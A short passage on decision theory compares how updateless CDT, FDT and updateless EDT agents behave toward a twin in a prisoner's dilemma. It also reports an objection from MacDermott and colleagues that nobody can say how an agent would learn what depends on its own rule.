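Even with both changes, a causal agent doesn't always follow the policy that Cooper and colleagues count as ex ante optimal. The twin in the last column runs the same source code as the agent, but physically changing the agent's rule would not change her twin's, so an updateless CDT agent defects. An FDT agent cooperates because she treats both rules as results of the same computation. MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how she could learn from observation what depends on her rule in this sense. An updateless EDT agent needs to know only how agents with different rules tend to fare. MacDermott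 and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.
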